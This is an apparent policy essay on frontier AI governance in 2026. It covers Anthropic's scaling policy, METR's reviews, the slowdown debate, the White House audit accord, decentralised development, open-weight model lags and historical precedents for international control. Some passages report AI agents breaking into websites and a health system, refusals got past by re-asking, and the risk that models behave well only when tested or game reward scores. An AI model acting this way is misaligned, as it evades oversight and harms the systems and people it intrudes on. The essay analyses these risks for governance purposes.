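Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to slow down or stop, even if nobody else did, when it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Version 3.0 dropped those commitments. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

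Under the new version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of its safety plans. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do. Anthropic can change any of this at any time, so Mowshowitz reads the policy as a plan of action that depends on trust.

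Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He has long argued for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier, because if the most careful company stopped and the others didn't, it would lose its influence and leave less careful companies at the frontier.

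This argument has some merit, but it could justify almost any speed as long as a competitor is close behind. A promise to stop is most valuable when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, which is also when the company will be most tempted to rewrite the promise if it can. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, proposes a reasonable test: if Anthropic is in the lead and doesn't follow the rules it wants for everyone, voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anthropic hasn't committed to following those rules.

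### What METR could see

Outside review could make up for some of this, because reviewers can check what a company reports about itself. The best-known reviewer is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the autumn METR published three reviews of Anthropic alone.

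Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

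That last doubt about Anthropic's methods makes a reassuring result much less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that safe models always pass the tests. If the tests detect nine in ten dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If they detect only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%. A dangerous model could pass, for example, by recognising the tests and behaving well during them, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations.

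Limited capability is good protection while it lasts, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims. But METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

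| METR's review of Anthropic | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of one risk report | Anything, or the whole review; it removed nothing | Risk is low, mostly because capabilities are limited |
| Automated research, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Risk from July's models was low, but they may have crossed an early warning threshold |
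| Speed of progress, 5 November | About 11 weeks of internal data, and staff interviews | Non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence | Progress is about twice as fast as a year earlier |

The second finding in the table comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The third is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

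McCandlish's safety argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it isn't a reason to prevent everyone outside Anthropic from acting on it. A government inspector could read the same material in confidence and order a delay, whereas METR could publish only what Anthropic left in.

In September Amodei compared METR and other evaluators working inside AI companies to bank supervisors. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has too few staff, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with employees of those companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, which no bank can do to its supervisor. METR discloses these ties itself, takes no payment from the companies beyond free use of their models, and was blunt about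 Anthropic in October, so its lack of power seems a bigger problem than its honesty.

### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, backed him. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

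The argument for AI companies slowing down together is that a company slowing down alone loses customers and influence while the danger from its rivals remains. Gan's race model supports this, because one laboratory in the model achieved little by slowing down alone.

Still, companies can do more alone than this suggests. OpenAI held back a model and paused training. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to improve safety, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is right, the company could halve its rate of progress and still move as fast as it did a year ago. METR's data end in late October, which may be too early to show any effect of Amodei's call.

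An agreement between AI companies to slow down could violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back better products because customers lose out. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

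The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be nervous about any explicit promise between rivals. A company can still slow down by itself or ask for a law that binds everyone, and the suit hasn't stopped companies from talking to each other. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body since July, due to launch by early 2027. Among other tasks, it would define how companies report incidents. Görgen objects that companies that concealed their own incidents would be writing the rules.

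OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

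The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity takes little computation and gives laboratories a single number they could write into an agreement.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and could make it much better at a task without improving its prediction of text. That shift could also make safety worse,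 because a model trained this way may learn to get high scores by methods its developers didn't want.

Kaplan's objections are convincing, but they apply more to perplexity than to the idea of a limit. Laboratories could combine several measures of ability, though this would give them more to argue about. They would also need someone to check the results, since each would gain by understating its own model's abilities.

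### The White House accord

The agreement that companies reached on 29 September calls for four layers of control at each company but doesn't limit capabilities. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. A separate internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's directors should then receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

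Eastland points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the word "should" matters. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model (Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*). The auditors' reports go to each company's directors, not to any public authority. The directors are supposed to make sure problems get fixed, but the company does not have to stop training in the meantime. A committee of directors is also a weak check when one person controls the company, as Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

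Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He didn't define the committee's membership or powers.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the accord added little to their commitments. It may have changed the government's position more. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters want slower AI development, and David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to the text quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. That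 will make it somewhat harder for them to oppose a law requiring audits.

### The same incidents under a state project

If a single state project had run OpenAI's agents in 2026, outsiders would probably still have discovered some of the break-ins. Transluce could have found the intrusions into the two federal websites no matter who had sent the agents. But the public would be much less likely to know that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed its tests, because a secret project has no public launch to cancel. Staff worried about poor monitoring would have risked prosecution by taking classified details to a newspaper. METR would have needed the government's permission to publish even a redacted review.

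The Medicare breach could also have been far more serious. If the agent had belonged to the American government rather than a company, its presence in an ally's health system would have looked like espionage instead of negligence, and officials would have had diplomatic reasons to conceal it, in addition to their embarrassment. If the agent had broken into a Chinese system instead, Beijing might not have believed it was an accident.

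A state project could shelve a model without losing customers, and its teams could agree to slow down without breaking competition law. Its managers would also have less reason than a company's to rush a test for a product launch, although a race with China could put them under similar pressure.

Private companies keep secrets too, as OpenAI's delay over Medicare and Anthropic's redactions show, but outsiders have more ways to get information from a company than from a government. The European Commission could formally demand answers from OpenAI about its escaped agents, under threat of a fine, but it could hardly do that to the US government.

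## Deliberately spreading AI development among many actors

Outsiders learned a good deal about AI companies in 2026 because the companies were separate from the government and from each other. But nobody planned this separation. A handful of companies happened to have enough money to build frontier models, and their number could easily shrink. Some people want to spread AI development widely on purpose and make this safe through liability law, technical defences or licensed private regulators. Their approach differs from ungoverned development, in which restraint is voluntary.

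### What a central authority can't know

The classic argument for leaving decisions to many people comes from economics. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle this week. Everyone has some such knowledge that nobody else has. A central board could collect it only as statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter. He concluded that the people who know the circumstances should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

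Distributed development suits some uses of AI that the people running a national AGI project would be unlikely to think of. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

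But neither the broadcaster nor the farmers needed a frontier model, so this argument supports spreading the use of AI more than spreading the training of the most capable models. A developer also learns very little from prices about the harm its model might do to strangers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) discusses mechanisms that would measure and price such risks. Insurance could do this for common accidents, but insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes.

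### Ostrom's irrigation systems

Polycentric governance is governance by many overlapping decision-making centres, none of which is supreme. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize in 2009 for studying how people manage resources that anyone can overuse, such as forests and water. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she challenged the presumption that governments always manage these resources better than the people who use them.

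In Nepal, Ostrom and her colleagues compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by a government agency. The agency's systems were often better engineered, but the farmers' systems were on average in better repair, delivered more water and produced larger harvests. One reason was that upstream farmers needed their downstream neighbours to help with repairs, so they had to share the water. A permanent concrete dam could remove the need for that help, and the downstream farmers would then lose their bargaining power.

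Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource tended to have eight features in common. The arrangements set clear limits on who may use the resource, fit their rules to local conditions and let users help change those rules. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small, and users can settle disputes at little expense. The government accepts the users' right to organise, and small groups form part of larger ones.

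Frontier AI has only some of these features. The leading developers are few and know each other, but once a company publishes its weights, nobody can limit who uses them. A farmer can see a neighbour taking too much water, but a laboratory can hide a training run. Penalties that start small work when a first offence does little damage, but a first offence involving a model that could help cause a pandemic may do far more. Nepal's farmers also made their own rules and suffered when those rules failed, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in making the rules.

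Ostrom also reports that people in experiments overused a shared resource less when they could talk to each other, contrary to what game theory predicted. Rival AI companies may find it difficult even to talk, because the lawsuit over their proposed slowdown makes doing so legally risky.

### Howard's "haves" and "have-nots"

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, is mainly concerned with who has the most powerful models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from the fact that people can use any general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, to cause harm. A regulator that insists on safe models must therefore keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as a filtered chatbot. People inside the companies would still have the full model and could study its weights, retrain it and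 use it to build a better one, so their advantage would grow. Anyone who wanted power would then try to train a model, steal one, or get a senior job at a company or in the government department that issues licences.

He would instead regulate risky uses such as medicine, make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. He expects open models to make society safer because most people aren't malicious and many more experts could look for dangers.

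Events in 2026 supported Howard's main worry. American officials decided which organisations could use Mythos 5, and AI companies had access to their strongest models months before the public did. Other parts of the essay look less plausible now. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million and thought volunteers could train one by pooling their gaming computers, so he concluded that limits on computing power would be useless. Frontier developers now spend billions, which widens the gap between insiders and outsiders but also makes the developers easier to find and regulate. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was below 1%.

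His weakest claim is that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Developers use models when they test them, and OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test. His follow-up, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), more usefully distinguishes release from deployment. Release means giving others the weights and code, while deployment means running a system that uses them, which a company can do internally. A rule on deployment could have covered OpenAI's test without preventing anyone from publishing weights, but it would do little to stop a criminal who downloads the weights and ignores the rule.

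### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks decentralisation is safe only if defence is easier than attack. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) therefore wants people to speed up defensive technologies in particular, and to choose ones that don't give central authorities more power.

He imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. Once its genetic sequence is known, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it, and air filters slow its spread. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. If those people infected nobody, each case would cause 60% fewer infections on average, so the outbreak would shrink as long as each case had previously caused fewer than 2.5. A measles case can cause 12 or more infections where nobody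 is immune. Against a virus that infectious, filters and ventilation would have to prevent about four-fifths of infections before the precautions taken by 60% of people would be enough.

Buterin also argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He thinks militaries are the actors most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. This is a good objection to a state project that works closely with the armed forces.

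He prefers to regulate AI through liability for users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, to give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would stop working unless it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep their own running.

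Any one of the three bodies could thus stop most advanced AI within about a week. That is a lot of central power for a decentralised scheme, but a body could use it only to stop everyone, which would help a would-be dictator much less than getting ahead of everyone else.

### How far open-weight models trail

Advanced AI spreads today mainly through open-weight models. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 worldwide in June, people who ran open models on their own computers could still use them.

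Publishing weights doesn't spread the ability to build the next model, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. Users still depend on a few developers to keep publishing weights, and the best of those developers are Chinese.

The best open models are now a few months behind the best closed models available to the public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a closed model had first matched each open model's score. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, estimate the lag in hacking ability.

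| What the estimate covers | Date in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 December | 93 days |
| General ability of the best American open model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 3 December | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July | 4–7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October | 6–7 months |

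The real gap is probably larger, because companies keep stronger models to themselves. Public tests also seem to understate it. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without undoing the training, by asking again a few times. Hacking with open models is also cheap. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

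Developers can delay a release to give defenders time to prepare. The Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay helps, but two weeks is very little time to repair the world's software.

### Licensed private regulators

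If many companies develop AI, someone still has to supervise them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes spreading that work among private organisations too. They argue that governments struggle to turn laws into technical rules quickly, while industry standards bodies have no democratic right to settle political questions. Engineers can write a safety standard for steamboat boilers because everyone agrees that boilers shouldn't explode, but people disagree about when an algorithm discriminates unfairly, so in their view an accountable government should settle that question.

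In their system, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, get a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Every carmaker must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the carmaker (perhaps by analysing data from its cars) and can fine it. The government audits the private regulators.

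An ordinary auditor has less power than Hadfield and Clark's regulators because it checks a company against rules that someone else wrote. The evaluators that the FRONTIER Act would license are closer to auditors. The private bodies that Dean Ball wants governments to charter would supervise companies more broadly, so they are more like those regulators.

### Who pays and who checks the checker

Because the regulated company pays the private regulator, the regulator is tempted to demand less, which would probably lower its clients' costs and attract more of them. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because they must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licences. This works only if the government can tell when a regulator is failing to achieve them.

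Cars crash often enough for the government to compare regulators by crash rates, but AI catastrophes should be rare even under a bad regulator. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lax regulator's clients have a 5% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 95% under the strict regulator and 77% under the lax one. If the government initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be strict or lax, five years without a catastrophe would make it only 55% confident that the regulator was strict.

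The government could learn more by giving private regulators models with planted faults and counting how many faults they find. But it would need experts who could plant realistic faults, so a regulatory market might mean that a government needs fewer but equally skilled experts.

Changing who pays can also help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, some factories were given randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and knew that their measurements might be repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Assigning private regulators at random would probably make them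 more honest too, but it would remove the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to encourage better methods.

Standards could also fall if companies can choose regulators from other countries. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to work in many countries, and suggest that governments could recognise each other's arrangements. A company might then pick a regulator from the country that audits regulators least, unless other governments refused to recognise that regulator.

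Regulatory markets seem better suited to the thousands of banks, carmakers and employers that use AI than to the few companies that train frontier models. A handful of developers can't support many competing regulators, and each would depend on a few clients, as would the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work everywhere, and most of their examples concern particular uses of AI.

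### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom raises a serious objection to wide distribution in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn mostly useful inventions and some with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been one if they had been easy to make from ordinary materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating globally.

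The danger grows with the number of people who can act, as it does in the unilateralist's curse. Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. The chance that at least one person would do so is 0.001% if ten people have the means and 63% if a million do.

Bostrom discusses an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to check. He is exploring what prevention might require, not simply recommending the tag. But Buterin cites it as an example of the centralised control he wants to avoid.

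Rules for chipmakers and data centres might make such surveillance unnecessary. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to the rules for drug factories, which are a nuisance for a few large firms and hardly affect anyone else. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that, as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly draconian surveillance to enforce a licence. Both could be right at different times. Few firms can train a frontier model today, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If that continues, controls on data centres could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but delaying it much longer would require monitoring home computers.

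The case for wide distribution assumes that defenders with roughly the same AI as attackers can stop most attacks, and that society can survive the rest. If so, spreading AI widely protects against tyranny while keeping the harm from attacks tolerable. But if one attacker can do irreparable damage before anyone responds, some central control is hard to avoid. Buterin largely accepts this, and thinks that decentralisation without better defences risks either catastrophe or permanent rule by someone who promises protection.

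### Attack and defence in software

Software gives defenders an advantage, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to hundreds of millions of people. According to Anthropic, its Opus 4.6 model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025. In April, after getting early access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*).

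These impressive results came from giving defenders a closed model before everyone else had it, so they support delaying release more than they support openness. Open models have helped defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

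Installing a fix quickly matters as much as finding the software flaw. Some Firefox fixes become public before users receive the update that contains them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Suppose open models gain a new hacking ability six months after closed ones. A browser maker that needs one month to find and distribute repairs can easily finish before then. A hospital that needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment remains exposed for 18 months. Wide access is therefore much safer for well-maintained software than for old, rarely updated systems.

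### Attack and defence in biology

Biology probably favours attackers more. A virus copies itself, and human bodies can't be updated remotely like software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, but the first vaccines backed by full trials didn't reach the public until December, by which time the virus had killed more than a million people.

Attackers also face difficulties. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. This suggests practical skill is a serious obstacle, though a capable AI model might help people overcome it. Measurements of AI models' hacking ability can't show how soon this will happen, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

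The defences that Buterin wants would help, but installing air filters and monitoring in most of the world takes years, and open models are only months behind closed ones. Until those defences are in place, the case for publishing weights is much weaker for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers could leave dangerous biology out of the training data and publish the resulting model, although a skilled attacker with the right data might be able to restore the missing knowledge.

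### Losing influence without a coup

Good defences wouldn't remove every danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no person or AI system seizes power. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. The downstream farmers in Nepal were in a similar position once a dam meant nobody needed their labour.

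Competition among many developers could speed this up. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster, and a country that protects the slower companies may fall behind others. Giving AI more control can therefore look sensible to each company and country.

Buterin admits that decentralising AI offers no good way to prevent humanity as a whole from losing power to AI. He proposes building tools that respond to their users, rather than building highly autonomous agents, and eventually connecting human brains closely to computers. But companies already find agents very useful, and brain implants are far from ready for most people.

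A single state project could in principle keep some work for humans, but people would then depend on whoever ran the project. A government could also leave AI in private hands, tax its profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would have less bargaining power than they have now, because people who live on a government payment can't strike.

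## AGI projects run jointly by several governments

Several governments could own or oversee an AGI project together, which is roughly what Dario Amodei would prefer. The alternatives are risky because no other country can easily restrain a government that builds AGI alone, and there may be no way to stop a reckless developer if many build it independently. Countries have shared control of other technologies before, with very mixed results.

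### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with consultants led by David Lilienthal, concluded that inspections alone couldn't keep countries from turning nuclear fuel into weapons. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The Authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

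Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how. Violators would face swift punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto.

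Baruch also pointed out that giving one body a monopoly makes violations easier to spot. If only the Authority may run a dangerous plant, anyone else's plant is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for. A single international AGI project would have the same advantage, since any other giant training run would break the rules, whatever kind of model it produced.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only then consider how to check compliance. His proposal also kept the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Moscow could still veto them in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

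The Soviet Union had good reason to dislike the order of steps in Baruch's plan, because he wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave anything up. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could have withdrawn after the survey with all its bombs and much better intelligence.

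A fairer order might not have been enough. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says that American officials never considered concessions on the main plan, because they relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

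Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One of these problems would also arise in negotiations over AGI. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets, which Stalin saw as a danger in itself. AI inspectors might avoid some of this difficulty, since a device on a chip could confirm how heavily the chip is being used without revealing what it computes. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. Countries would therefore have more to fear from a rival that cheated.

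The most useful lesson is probably about the order of concessions. An American-led AGI project would repeat Baruch's mistake if it asked China to stop training models and open its data centres before receiving any share of control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

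### Inspectors and physicists

In 1957, governments settled for a weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, so it is closer to a regulator than to a builder. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar agency for frontier AI and points out that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA.

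The IAEA can't punish anyone directly. Its board can report a violation to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the IAEA's inspections more force by forbidding members to export nuclear material to countries that don't accept the agency's safeguards. Even so, North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

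An AI agency would have some advantages over the IAEA. Belfield notes that each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many of the steps in making AI chips can be carried out by only one to three companies. A huge data centre is also hard to hide. But theft would be harder to detect, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, while inspectors can find missing uranium by weighing what remains. The IAEA also took more than a decade to agree on its standard inspection rules, which is far too slow if AGI is close.

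European countries founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory, in 1954, when particle accelerators had become too expensive for any small country in Europe to build alone, much as frontier AI is now too expensive for any university. CERN's members decide on each new accelerator separately, so they never have to commit all the money at once. Governments could fund a joint AI project the same way, one generation of models at a time.

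CERN can share its results freely because they have little military use. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. An AGI project could hardly make either commitment, so Belfield thinks a joint project including both the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable.

| | IAEA | CERN | Intelsat, under its 1964 agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
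| What members share | Inspection and technical help | Laboratories and results | A commercial satellite network |
| Votes | One per country in the general conference, and a smaller board for most business | One per country | In proportion to expected use, with the United States above 50% |
| Money | Contributions based largely on national income | Contributions based on national income | Investment by members, who also pay for use and receive returns |
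| Enforcement | Reports to the Security Council, backed by export rules | Members can expel a country that breaks its obligations | A ban on regional rivals, backed by American control of rockets |

### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global satellite network, had to share something of large commercial and strategic value. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the organisation began.

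In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it wanted to build a satellite system. Its planned medium-altitude satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mostly have served rich countries. The government wanted a network that also reached poorer countries, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. President Kennedy also wanted a quick success in space, and he announced a global satellite system in May 1961, in the same speech that set the goal of landing on the moon.

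American officials disagreed about who should own the satellite system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it thought legislation would take too long, while the State Department wanted public ownership so that diplomats could negotiate. As a compromise, Congress created COMSAT in August 1962, a private company with 15 directors, three of them chosen by the president. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors. Congress also told it to work with other countries, although no one in the government had a serious plan for how to do this.

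The negotiations took only two years. The United States kept the UN out, fearing that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that developing countries would demand one vote each. It negotiated instead with Canada, Japan, Australia and the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. The Europeans thought about threatening to build a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology.

Under the interim agreements of August 1964, votes depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and American domestic calls over very long distances, such as those to Hawaii. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as others joined, but never below 50.5%.

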